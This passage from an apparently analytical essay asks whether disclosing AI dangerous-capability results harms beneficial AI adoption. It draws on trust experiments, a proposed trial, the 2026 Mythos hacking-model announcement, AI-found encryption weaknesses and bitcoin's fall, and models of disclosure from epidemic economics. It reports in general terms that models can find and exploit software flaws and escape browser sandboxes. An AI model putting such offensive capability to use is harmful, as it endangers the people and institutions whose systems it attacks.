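A randomised experiment avoids the main weakness of these surveys. If researchers choose at random who reads an alarming message, the readers and non-readers should otherwise be alike, so any later difference between them must come from the message or from luck.

In spring 2024, Nikolova and Angrisani ran such a trial with 1,491 American adults, reported in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (2025). Half read three short texts about AI, one each on the language abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a program that detects cervical cancer in images, and romantic chatbots such as Replika. The other half read about non-AI research in the same three fields, such as how babies learn language from rhythm. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance it described.

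People trusted the AI advances less than the other advances in every field. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for relationships. The differences are large for language and relationships, but they don't mean that reading about AI lowered anyone's trust in it, because each group rated different things. Someone who trusts a chatbot girlfriend less than a study of brain chemistry may have held that opinion before reading about either.

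The researchers also asked whether each text made people afraid. By their estimates, fear accounted for about 16% of the trust gap in language, 10% in relationships and 7% in medicine. Excitement and the expected benefit to humanity accounted for more of the gap in medicine and relationships. The researchers did not randomly assign who felt afraid, though, so these shares rest on correlations within the experiment. The texts described advances rather than dangers, and nobody recorded whether participants used AI differently afterwards.

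*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, reports a finding by Hoes and Gilardi that reading that AI might threaten human existence made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. This counts against critics' argument that such warnings distract from present harms, at least for individual readers.

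The first half of the result matters more for the fear effect, because it suggests that a warning can raise the risk people perceive from AI. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern but not use, so the result doesn't show whether people then use AI less. Their messages were also general warnings about human survival, not findings about a particular model.

### An experiment that would answer the question

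To measure the fear effect directly, researchers would have to show people real dangerous-capability results and then track how much they use AI. A good design would need at least five groups, chosen at random from a panel that includes both users and non-users:

| Group | What they read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | News about an unrelated technology | To estimate what use would have been anyway |
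| Misuse | A true finding that a model can break into well-protected systems | To measure the response to a dangerous ability |
| Misuse with safeguards | The same finding, with an account of the safeguards | To see whether containment reassures people |
| Conduct | A true finding that an assistant can leak its user's data | To compare a danger that users can avoid |
| Ability | A true report that the same model is very good at repairing software | To separate the model's appeal from the alarm |

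Participants would agree in advance to share records of their AI use, since people remember their own habits badly. The researchers would collect records for four weeks before the first message and twelve weeks after it. They would repeat the message in different words each week for a month, because people who follow the news usually see an important story more than once. They should also choose findings that had received little coverage, or start on the day of publication. Otherwise the control group would already have read the same news.

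The main outcome would be the share of people in each group who use a chatbot in a given week. The researchers should also record what people use AI for, whether they give it access to their email or bank accounts, and whether they switch to another company's product. If an assistant leaks private data, disconnecting it from a bank account is probably a good decision, so the researchers should not count that as lost beneficial adoption. They should ask only a random half of each group how risky they think AI is, because the questions themselves may frighten people.

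The trial would have to be large. If half the control group used a chatbot in a given week, the trial would need about 4,300 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall to 47%. Adjusting for each person's earlier use would reduce this to about 1,600 per group if earlier and later use had a correlation of 0.8. Five groups would then need about 8,000 people in total. If such a trial found no difference, it would rule out a loss of more than about two percentage points. Detecting a loss of one point would take about nine times as many participants.

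Even a trial of this size would miss part of the effect, because it follows individuals, and employers often decide which tools their staff can use. Gallup finds that, in organisations that have adopted AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. This is another correlation, and managers may encourage AI most where it is most useful. To test for an effect through managers, researchers could run a second trial in which they send the finding to managers at a random half of the companies, then compare AI use among all staff in the two groups, including those who never heard about the finding.

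## What happened after alarming findings were announced in 2026?

Nobody has run that trial, but two announcements in 2026 show how people reacted to real findings. In April, Anthropic revealed a model that it considered too good at hacking to release. The news alarmed governments and banks, but the use of AI did not visibly drop. In December, American and British agencies confirmed that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. After these warnings, the price of bitcoin collapsed.

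### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March, after a data leak. Anthropic said the model had found "thousands" of major flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that misuse of this ability could endanger economies, public safety and national security. CP24's *What do we know about Anthropic’s Mythos amid rising concerns?*, a Reuters explainer, reports that outside experts feared the model could find and exploit unknown flaws faster than companies could repair them. They worried especially about banks, which rely on interconnected and often decades-old systems.

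When Anthropic announced the danger, it also announced that it was limiting access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave the model to Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and other technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could strengthen their defences.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell promptly briefed the heads of major American banks on the risks. British authorities held similar talks with banks and cybersecurity officials. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank and heads the German banking association, said that banks were in close contact with their European regulators.

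The day after the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model had an easier job than a real attacker because the testers had turned "sandboxing" off. A sandbox confines the code from a web page so that an attack on the browser can't reach the rest of the computer. His argument was a fair reply to talk of imminent disaster, but it was reassuring for less than five months, because by 1 September OpenAI was reporting that GPT-6 Astra could break out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer.

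Marcus also argued that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, at least in a simplified setting. If so, Mythos was less of a breakthrough, but restricting its release protected the public less than it seemed to, because nobody can restrict a model that people have already downloaded.

His last reason was that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. A June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), supports him only in part. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them. Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws doesn't settle this, because an older model or a team of people with the same time and money might also have found many of them.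 Defenders mostly need help finding flaws, while attackers also need working exploits, so the evidence was stronger for the alarming claim that Mythos could help attackers than for the encouraging claim that it could help defenders.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that when the safeguards block an answer, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic said that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable. This figure is a poor measure of how much useful work the safeguards prevented, because most people never ask a chatbot about software exploits, while a security engineer might run into the safeguards every day.

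### Did anyone stop using AI after Mythos?

In April, nobody outside Project Glasswing had access to Mythos, so its usage could not show whether the announcement had frightened the public away from AI. The vaccine pauses of 2021 made fear difficult to measure in the same way. Any loss of users after the Mythos announcement would have to appear in products people already used, such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's older models.

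There is little sign that the findings frightened people away from useful AI. The CP24 explainer describes briefings and meetings, but no bank or agency that paused its use of AI, though a firm that quietly postponed an AI project would probably not have made the news. Some institutions wanted more AI. The US government was planning to give major federal agencies a version of Mythos, even though the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Glasswing members adopted the model for defence, but Anthropic had selected them, so they don't show how a typical firm reacted.

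Overall use kept rising after April, but it was already growing quickly, so the surveys don't rule out a loss from alarm. Company accounts would not settle this either. If a company's sales were growing by 10% a month and it lost 5% of them to alarm in April, its sales would still rise by 4.5% that month and by 10% the next. Its quarterly accounts would show only slightly slower growth, which could have many other explanations.

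Anthropic's revenue would be especially hard to interpret. Fable 5 costs twice as much per unit of text as Opus 4.8, so a customer who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and used the same amount would pay twice as much. Higher revenue after June could come from the price, a better product or the publicity around Mythos, and it would not show whether fear had kept other customers away.

A better test would compare banks, whose leaders met with officials and heard the warning directly, with firms in other industries where AI use had been growing at the same rate. If growth slowed at the banks in the weeks after the meetings but continued elsewhere, the warning would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to count defensive uses separately, since a bank with frightened leaders might buy AI to check its own software but ban it for everything else.

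Investors seem to have expected people to use more AI. Shares in American software companies fell sharply on 9 April, and Reuters attributed the fall to renewed fears that AI would disrupt traditional firms. If investors had thought the danger would drive customers away from AI, they would have had little reason to sell shares in the companies AI might replace.

In the following months, governments concentrated on repairs. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called for quick action. They put the timescale at months, not years, but also expected AI to improve cyber defence over time (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). The US government then promoted a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that would use AI to help coordinate the response to software flaws. Experts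 thought its promises were overblown but agreed that it could help organisations decide what to repair first (Geller, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

### Two encryption findings in one week

Modern encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. The widely used RSA-2048 standard is secure only if it is hard to split a huge number into its prime factors. Bitcoin relies on a different problem involving elliptic curves. The owner of a bitcoin signs each payment with a secret number, and anyone can check the signature against a matching public number. A thief who could work out the secret number from the public one could spend the owner's coins.

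A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve both problems, so the US standards agency NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics. Governments and companies are gradually moving their systems to these standards.

For about two weeks in late November 2026, people on social media claimed that an AI had broken RSA. Elon Musk wrote that a "few people" had told him an AI lab could break RSA-2048 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*). The actual announcement, on 30 November, was much less dramatic. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers from Anthropic, only one of which contained an attack. It gave new ways for a future quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards, but the attack would need many times more operations than there are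 atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of post-quantum encryption.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption "currently in use". It described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" and told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint notice that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

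They don't strictly contradict each other. A threat can be significant for military secrets without being immediate or widespread, because an enemy can record an encrypted message today and read it in ten years. But someone wondering whether her savings were safe could find support for either answer.

The timing made the confusion worse. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, presented the NSA's notice as following Anthropic's papers, and many readers would have made the same connection. But the papers raised doubts about the new standards while the NSA was telling everyone to adopt them faster, so anyone who treated the two as one story would have thought the government was recommending encryption that had just come into question.

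The next day, the British National Cyber Security Centre said the encryption discovery was separate from Anthropic's research. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who said the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's papers. He also said that there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that people should not worry about their bank accounts. He would not name the algorithms.

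Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that the NSA had been referring to their work. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They planned to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

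### How much of bitcoin's fall came from the warnings?

*AI's growing "cry wolf" problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours that week, and that bitcoin had fallen by more than 40% since 4 September. Bitcoin was already falling before the government said anything, so the 40% fall can't all have been a reaction to the government's statement.

Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts Bitcoin's price early on 5 December at about half its 4 November level, which implies roughly $80,000 on that earlier date. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) gives the price just before the notices and around the joint statement. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) gives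 the low on 3 December, and Tangermann's *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (2026) gives the latest price.

| Date | What had happened | Bitcoin price |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | Before the rumours | roughly $80,000 |
| 1 December, close | After Anthropic's papers, before the NSA notice | about $59,600 |
| 3 December, low | The day after the notices | $50,926 |
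| 5 December, early | Before the joint statement | below $41,000 |
| 5 December | Just before the joint statement | about $43,300 |
| 5 December | Within three minutes of it | nearly $44,700 |
| 5 December, mid-afternoon | A few hours later | about $43,200 |
| 7 December | Two days later | about $46,500 |

On these figures, bitcoin lost about a quarter of its value in the four weeks before the notices, and then more than a quarter in four days. If it had kept falling at its November pace, it would have been worth about $57,000 on 5 December. The actual price that afternoon was about $14,000 lower. That difference is only a rough estimate of how much the warnings added to the decline, because bitcoin's price often moves sharply for no clear reason.

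Bitcoin's fall on 3 December is the best evidence that the warnings mattered. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports that Bitcoin was down almost 14% at its lowest point that day, while the S&P 500 index of American shares was down only 0.6% in early trading and European shares were little changed. If investors had been avoiding risk in general, shares would have fallen further. Analysts also cited growing expectations of higher interest rates, which had already made investors cautious. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment company CoinShares, attributed the fall only "in significant part" to fears about encryption.

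Some of the selling happened automatically, whether or not anyone was afraid. Exchanges liquidated more than $2.2 billion of cryptocurrency positions in 24 hours. When a trader has borrowed money to bet on a rising price and the price falls too far, the exchange liquidates the position, meaning it closes it automatically. These forced sales push the price down further and can trigger more liquidations, so a moderate amount of fear can cause a very large fall.

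The rumours started around mid-November, which makes it hard to say when the effect began. Part of the earlier price decline may also have come from fear about encryption, but the monthly figures cannot separate that part from whatever was already pushing the price down.

A fall in market value also differs from the fall in useful activity that Furno's model predicts. The $200 billion was a drop in what people thought their coins were worth, but the coins still worked. Someone who sold a bitcoin for $50,000 instead of $59,600 two days earlier received $9,600 less, and the buyer paid $9,600 less. To measure lost activity, we would need to know whether people made fewer payments with cryptocurrency or stopped using other services that depend on encryption, such as online banking.

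### Why the fear fell on bitcoin

In one respect, the encryption findings resemble epidemic test results more closely than the Mythos announcement does. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed", so their tests revealed an existing danger, as a Covid test reveals an infection nobody knew about. Bitcoin owners became more frightened even though the mathematics protecting their coins had not changed since the week before.

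The comparison is incomplete because a flaw is more dangerous once somebody can find it. An infected person is equally infectious whether or not a doctor has tested him, but a mathematical weakness harms nobody while it remains unknown. Two companies found the weakness within a few months, which suggests that others could find it too. According to the joint statement, American labs were not the only ones doing research. Some increase in fear was therefore justified even if the companies kept their methods secret.

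Bitcoin owners could also protect themselves by selling, whereas a bank customer worried about Mythos could not protect herself by giving up a chatbot. But selling bitcoin only passes the risk of theft to the buyer. Someone who stays home during an epidemic lowers his own risk and also infects fewer other people.

Cryptocurrency holders could also switch easily to bank deposits. Brent Donnelly, the president of the research firm Spectra Markets, told Reuters that money in a bank will still be there tomorrow if somebody hacks the bank, whereas cryptocurrency might not be. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment or compensate the customer, but bitcoin has no operator who could do either. Similarly, most women who gave up newer contraceptive pills in 1995 switched to an alternative that worked as well.

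Bitcoin also has weak containment because no company can send everyone an update, so its users and developers have to agree on one. The bank Standard Chartered warned that this way of making decisions could slow the upgrade, and halved its forecast for bitcoin's price in 2027 to $100,000. By contrast, Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who used reputable services and automatic updates would get the improvement without doing anything.

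Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, was more hopeful. He compared bitcoin's price to a bet on whether its developers will finish the upgrade before quantum computers arrive, and he expected the alarm to make them hurry (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). If he is right, some of the fear will have done good, as it does in an epidemic when it keeps people from infecting each other.

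It is not yet clear whether the owners overreacted. Bitcoin's price fell from $59,600 to $43,200 between 1 and 5 December. If the only cause was a greater perceived chance that bitcoin would become worthless, owners raised their estimate of that chance by about 27 percentage points. That seems far too much given the official statements, but a price can also fall because people expect others to sell or expect fewer buyers in future. More importantly, none of the official statements said whether the weaknesses affected the elliptic curves that protect bitcoin. If they do, selling was a sensible response to a true warning.

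### Did the encryption warnings change how people use AI?

No usage data yet cover the days after the warnings. The next Gallup and Census figures will be hard to interpret because the December holidays change how much people work.

The closest thing to early evidence is Anthropic's share price, which rose more than 15% on 30 November. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the rise to investors who believed the company might have built a model capable of crippling the web. The shares were still holding up the next morning, after the papers had turned out to be much less dramatic. A share price reflects expected profits, so it cannot show whether anyone used Claude less that week. The rise does suggest that investors took a frightening ability as a sign of a valuable product, as they seem to have done in April.

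The harm in December therefore fell on people who owned something the AI might break, while the company whose AI had supposedly broken it became more valuable. Furno's model can't represent this, because the people in it can respond to the disease only by working and going out less. A study that tracked only AI use would have missed the largest measured reaction of the year.

### How missing details let rumours spread

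The companies had a good reason to say little. Publishing their methods might help an attacker, and even naming the affected algorithm would show other researchers where to look. But without those details, every owner of an encrypted system had to guess whether the finding applied to them.

Some of the most influential guesses came from people with partial information. Matthew Prince runs Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic. After a briefing on the findings, he called them a "big deal" on the night of 2 December and, in a post he later deleted, suggested they were worse than a break of RSA-2048. He also told people to assume that two common methods were affected, including the one bitcoin uses to sign transactions, according to Euronews' *Bitcoin sinks to two-year low after NSA warning on AI and cryptography* (2026). Readers had good reason to believe him because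 he had been briefed, but they could not check his claims. Bitcoin's steepest fall came the next morning.

Employees of the AI companies had helped start the speculation. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions their vague posts on social media, along with researchers who said they had seen the findings. The rumour that RSA had been broken continued even after one of these researchers, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, called a result "very significant" but said it did not concern RSA.

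Anthropic's papers of 30 November caused less alarm than the finding announced on 2 December. Cryptographers could read the attack in the papers, work out how many operations it needed and explain within a day why it threatened nobody. They had no such details about the second finding. This supports the idea that details calm people, but the second finding was also more serious, which probably explains some of the extra alarm.

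The joint statement shows how little a general reassurance can achieve. Bitcoin rose by about 3% within three minutes but lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon. The statement said the public faced no immediate threat, but it did not say whether bitcoin's signatures were affected, which mattered most to owners. The higher price on 7 December may reflect some delayed relief, or only the usual rebound after a crash.

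### Will people believe the next warning?

Sabin describes a pattern in which rumours of a catastrophic discovery spread, prominent people make them sound worse, and companies and officials then explain that the problem is less serious. People who have been through this several times might ignore a warning about a danger that is as bad as it sounds. She gives an earlier example from October, when flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, led to fears that the internet would go offline. The flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit than the first warnings suggested.

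The NSA's warning was true, and Britain's agency confirmed it. The false claim that AI had broken RSA came from social media. People who remember only that everyone panicked and nothing happened may still trust the agencies less. Successful repairs could also reduce trust, because if everyone replaces the weak encryption in time, there will be no disaster and the warning will look unnecessary to anyone who did not follow the work.

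Responding to an alarm can also cause problems for the people who maintain computer systems. In November, companies rushed to repair a critical flaw in the programming language Java that researchers had found with AI, and the hurried repairs caused widespread outages. An administrator whose repair took a bank offline might reasonably wait a few days before making the next one.

How much doubt about warnings is dangerous depends on the cost of responding and the cost of an attack. Suppose an emergency repair costs a company $20,000 and a successful attack would cost it $500,000. The repair is worth making if the chance of an attack without it is above 4%, so the company should respond even if nine in ten warnings are false alarms. Repeated false alarms would lead it to the wrong decision only if they made it estimate the chance at below 4% when the true chance was higher. Most people do not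 calculate like this, and a few memorable false alarms might make them ignore later warnings.

So far, investors show no sign of this fatigue. By December they had seen Mythos, the PHP scare and two weeks of false claims about RSA, yet bitcoin still had its steepest weekly fall since at least 2022. But investors may react to a warning they doubt, because they can lose money if others believe it. The rest of the public has no such reason to keep paying attention. In the Japanese experiments on Covid news, pessimistic items had little effect on perceived risk once the official emergency was over, a hint that people can stop responding.

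## When would publishing do more harm than good?

To judge whether a developer should have published a test result, we need to add up the effects on everyone:

effect of disclosure on welfare = harm avoided because developers, defenders and governments act on it + gains from better-informed use − benefits lost when people avoid useful AI − harm from details that help attackers

Each term compares what happens after disclosure with what would have happened without it. Suppose a developer tells a government privately about a danger, and the government gets it fixed. If the developer then announces the danger to the public, the fix doesn't count as a benefit of the announcement.

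### What each term covers

Publishing prevents harm through new safeguards, repairs to weak systems and better laws. Researchers can count some of these actions. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release. But a count of repairs doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, and for biological weapons there are only expert estimates.

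People make better-informed use of AI when they disconnect an unreliable assistant from a bank account, choose the safer of two models for a hospital, or start using a model because the tests show how good it is. Researchers could measure much of this by tracking what people switch to and how many mistakes follow.

A fall in AI use counts as a harm of publishing only to the extent that the lost use was beneficial. Researchers can measure how far use falls with a randomised trial, and they can survey people on how much money they would want in return for a month without AI. It is harder to tell how much of the lost use was beneficial.

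Help to attackers is the hardest term to measure, because attackers can't be surveyed and might have found the information anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the release of AI models that also works for published methods. The expected help to a group by a certain date is the usefulness of the release multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year, so the expected help to them is only 39% of the release's full usefulness. For ordinary defenders, who find substitutes more slowly, it is 50%. Amateur attackers with no other source get almost the full benefit. These rates are assumed, not measured, but the formula shows why publishing a method may matter more for amateurs than for a hostile state.

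Some details are riskier to publish than others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. A report that a test found an ability need not include those methods.

Defenders must also be able to use what they learn. Landolt and colleagues describe work by the economist Canann, who found that disclosing software flaws improves welfare only if attackers can find flaws easily enough to attack anyway and enough users still install the repairs. AI is making flaws easier to find, so secrecy protects less than it used to. But AI has also cut the time attackers need to turn a published repair into a working attack from days or weeks to hours, which makes disclosure more dangerous for users who update slowly.

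### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 million people use AI and each gains $200 a year from it, or $20 billion in total. A developer publishes a frightening result, and use falls by 1%. If the lost use was as valuable as the rest, people lose $200 million a year in benefits.

The same result also leads to repairs that make a $1 trillion disaster less likely. If the repairs cut the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.02 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.98%, they prevent $200 million of expected harm a year, which exactly offsets the loss.

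| Fall in use | How long it lasts | Benefits lost | Cut in the yearly chance of disaster that offsets the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One year | $200 million | 0.02 percentage points |
| 5% | One year | $1 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| 1% | One month | About $17 million | About 0.002 percentage points |
| 5% | One month | About $83 million | About 0.008 percentage points |

A cut of this size is more realistic if the risk was large to begin with. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes a tenth of the risk, which good safeguards might well achieve. If the chance is 0.1% a year, safeguards would have to remove the entire risk just to make up for a 5% fall that lasted a year.

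The loss could be smaller than shown in the table, because people usually give up the uses they value least. It could also be larger if, for example, a hospital stops using software that was catching errors harmful to patients.

Both effects in this calculation are hard to observe. A trial with thousands of participants would miss a 1% fall in use, and no record of past disasters could show that the yearly chance of one had dropped from 1% to 0.98%. The example still shows that someone who opposes publication on these grounds has to believe either that many people will avoid AI for a long time or that publication will do very little to reduce the danger.

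### Why true results should not alarm a rational public on average

Suppose a rational reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into hospital computers. A test detects this ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. An alarming result would raise her estimate to 69%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 3%. She expects an alarming result 26% of the time, so her average estimate after the test is 26% of 69% plus 74% of 3%, which is still 20%.

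Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, build their theory on the rule that, for any test, a rational person's expected belief after the result equals her belief before it. If she expected tomorrow's result to raise her estimate, she would already have a reason to raise it today. Publishing every result therefore can't frighten a rational public on average, though a single true result can.

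People's average behaviour can still change. A company might ban AI whenever it thinks the chance of this ability is above 50%. Its estimate stays at 20% without test results, so it never bans AI, but with them it bans AI 26% of the time. The company uses AI less on average but makes better decisions by its own standard, so a fall in use doesn't prove that publication did harm.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example is a prosecutor who must report the results of an investigation honestly but can choose how to investigate. The judge knows that 30 in every 100 defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that produces the most convictions points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge understands this and convicts all 60. She reaches the right verdict 70 times in 100, as often as if she had acquitted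 everyone, so the investigation harms the 30 innocent people she convicts without making her decisions any less accurate.

A rational person who acts alone can't expect to lose by learning a true result, because she could always ignore it. So true results can do harm on average only if readers misread them, the results change what other people do, or somebody selects which results readers see.

Selective reporting can shift readers' estimates a lot in the hospital example. If newspapers report only alarming results, and readers draw no conclusion from silence, their average estimate rises from 20% to 33%. If developers publish only reassuring results, it falls to about 7%. Readers who know the rule can correct for it. If they are sure that newspapers would have reported an alarming result, they treat silence as good news, and the average returns to 20%.

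The people in Furno's epidemic model misread the results because they take case counts at face value. A rational person would expect wider testing to find more cases and would allow for that. Furno acknowledges in a footnote that, in his model, more testing would always help the economy if people could see the true state of the epidemic.

He argues that even experts struggle to estimate current infections, since deaths and antibody surveys mostly reflect past ones. That is true, but this difficulty should make a rational person uncertain, not raise her estimate every time the authorities buy more tests. The AI equivalent would be a reader who sees three alarming model reports this year instead of one and concludes that AI has become three times as dangerous, when the developers had only run three times as many tests.

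### Alarm that corrects people and alarm that overshoots

The rule about averages applies to what the public expects, given its own initial estimate. Someone who knows more may reasonably expect true results to alarm people. If an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the model can break into hospitals, she puts the chance of an alarming result at 58%, so she expects the public's estimate to rise, on average, from 20% to about 41%.

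Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, a person expects better information to move other people's beliefs closer to her own. So if developers believe the public underestimates a danger, they should expect honest publication to cause alarm. If they are right about the danger, that alarm is warranted unless it raises people's estimates above the true risk.

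Excessive alarm does harm only if it leads to a worse decision. Suppose an AI assistant with access to a woman's bank account has a 2% chance each year of leaking her details, and a leak would cost her $1,000. Her expected loss is $20 a year and the convenience is worth $50 a year to her, so she should keep the account connected.

| What she believes | If convenience is worth $50 a year | If convenience is worth $10 a year |
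|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (complacent) | Stays connected, rightly | Stays connected, wrongly |
| 2% (correct) | Stays connected, rightly | Disconnects, rightly |
| 8% (excessive) | Disconnects, wrongly | Disconnects, rightly |

If the convenience is worth $50, the excessive estimate costs her $30 a year. If it is worth only $10, the same estimate leaves her $10 a year better off than when she was complacent. A study that measured only how many people overestimated the risk would not detect this difference.

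People can also be right about a danger and respond to it badly. The teacher who gives up her chatbot over a bioweapons finding may be right to be alarmed, but she still loses its help.

### What should a health authority reveal?

Even perfectly rational people may take more risks than is good for others. In an epidemic, a person who stays at home also protects strangers, but she may not take that into account. An authority might then be tempted to frighten her a little more than the facts justify. Economists have studied when this would work, assuming people know how the authority decides what to report.

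de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang (2021), in *Informing the Public About a Pandemic*, modelled a government that knows how severe a disease is and wants to influence how many people stay at home. Staying at home costs some people more than others. Each person weighs that cost against the danger of going out, which depends on the severity of the disease and on how many others are out. The United Nations, in a summary of the study, points out that each person who isolates makes it safer for everyone else, which gives the others less reason to isolate.

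The government can report an epidemic's severity truthfully every time, or it can follow a rule that sometimes misreports it. To downplay the disease, it calls all mild epidemics and some severe ones "mild". People know the rule, so a report of "mild" reassures them less, but when they hear it they can't tell which kind of epidemic they are in.

De Véricourt and colleagues prove that telling the whole truth is always best if the government gives the economy between half and four fifths of the weight, and health the rest. The government may do better to downplay the disease if the economy gets more than four fifths, or to exaggerate it if health gets more than half. If its priorities are very lopsided, it may do best to reveal nothing. Governments also have more reason to downplay a disease that affects people's incomes very unequally.

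The model supports openness fairly strongly, because its government should tell the truth even though people ignore their effect on others. It fits some responses to AI better than others. A company that repairs its computers protects both itself and the customers attackers could reach through it, much as a person who stays at home during an epidemic protects both themselves and others. Giving up a chatbot because of a bioweapons finding protects nobody, so rational people would keep using it, and an authority would gain nothing by hiding the finding.

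### Crowded hospitals and shared vigilance

In *Disclosure in epidemics*, Hu and Zhou (2022) found a case in which telling the whole truth is never best. People in their model don't know whether they will need a hospital bed, and more of them go to hospital when they think the disease is severe. Early in an epidemic, doctors can't tell who will need a bed either, so if more people come than there are beds, the hospital admits them at random and turns away some who need care.

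Suppose severity runs from 0 to 100, and the hospital is exactly full when people expect 50. The authority could announce "between 40 and 60" whenever the true level is in that range. If all levels in the range are equally likely, people who hear this expect 50. At a true level of 58, the announcement prevents overcrowding. At 42, it brings in some people who would otherwise have stayed home, but the hospital has room for them. Hu and Zhou prove that, with a well-chosen range, the gain exceeds the loss. Outside the range, the authority announces the true level, though in some cases the best range includes every level above a certain point. If there were always enough beds, full disclosure would be best.

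Security specialists could be scarce after a serious AI warning, as hospital beds are in an epidemic. A firm at little risk might hire the team that a hospital urgently needs. But the authority in Hu and Zhou's model has no good way to direct help to the right people, whereas a report on a software flaw can usually name the affected versions, so everyone else knows not to seek help. Hu and Zhou find that some vagueness still helps when screening is only partly effective. It should help much less when people can learn from the report whether they are affected.

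*Contagion Management through Information Disclosure* (Hedlund, Hernández-Chanto and Oyarzún, 2021) gives a different reason for withholding information. In its model, people meet in pairs and choose how careful to be, and each person's care can protect both. Sometimes one person's care makes the other's less necessary, as when one of two people in a room wears a very good mask. In such cases, full disclosure is best under fairly simple conditions. In other situations, care is worthwhile only if the other person is careful too. If this effect is strong, people jump from no care to maximum care once the risk of a dangerous meeting is high enough.

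The risk of transmission is highest when about half the population is infected, because an infected person is then most likely to meet an uninfected one. The authority does best to make the same announcement for these middle infection rates and some more extreme ones. People then take care at some rates where they would have done nothing had they known the exact figure. This is a different purpose from that of Hu and Zhou's authority, which is vague to keep people away from hospital.

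Some computer security works the same way. A company has little reason to pay for stronger encryption if none of its partners can read the new format, and bitcoin's users have to agree on an upgrade before it protects them. A vague warning might persuade all of them to act together. It might equally fail, because the model used by Hedlund and colleagues often also allows everyone to do nothing, although they assume that people settle on the most careful behaviour they can sustain.

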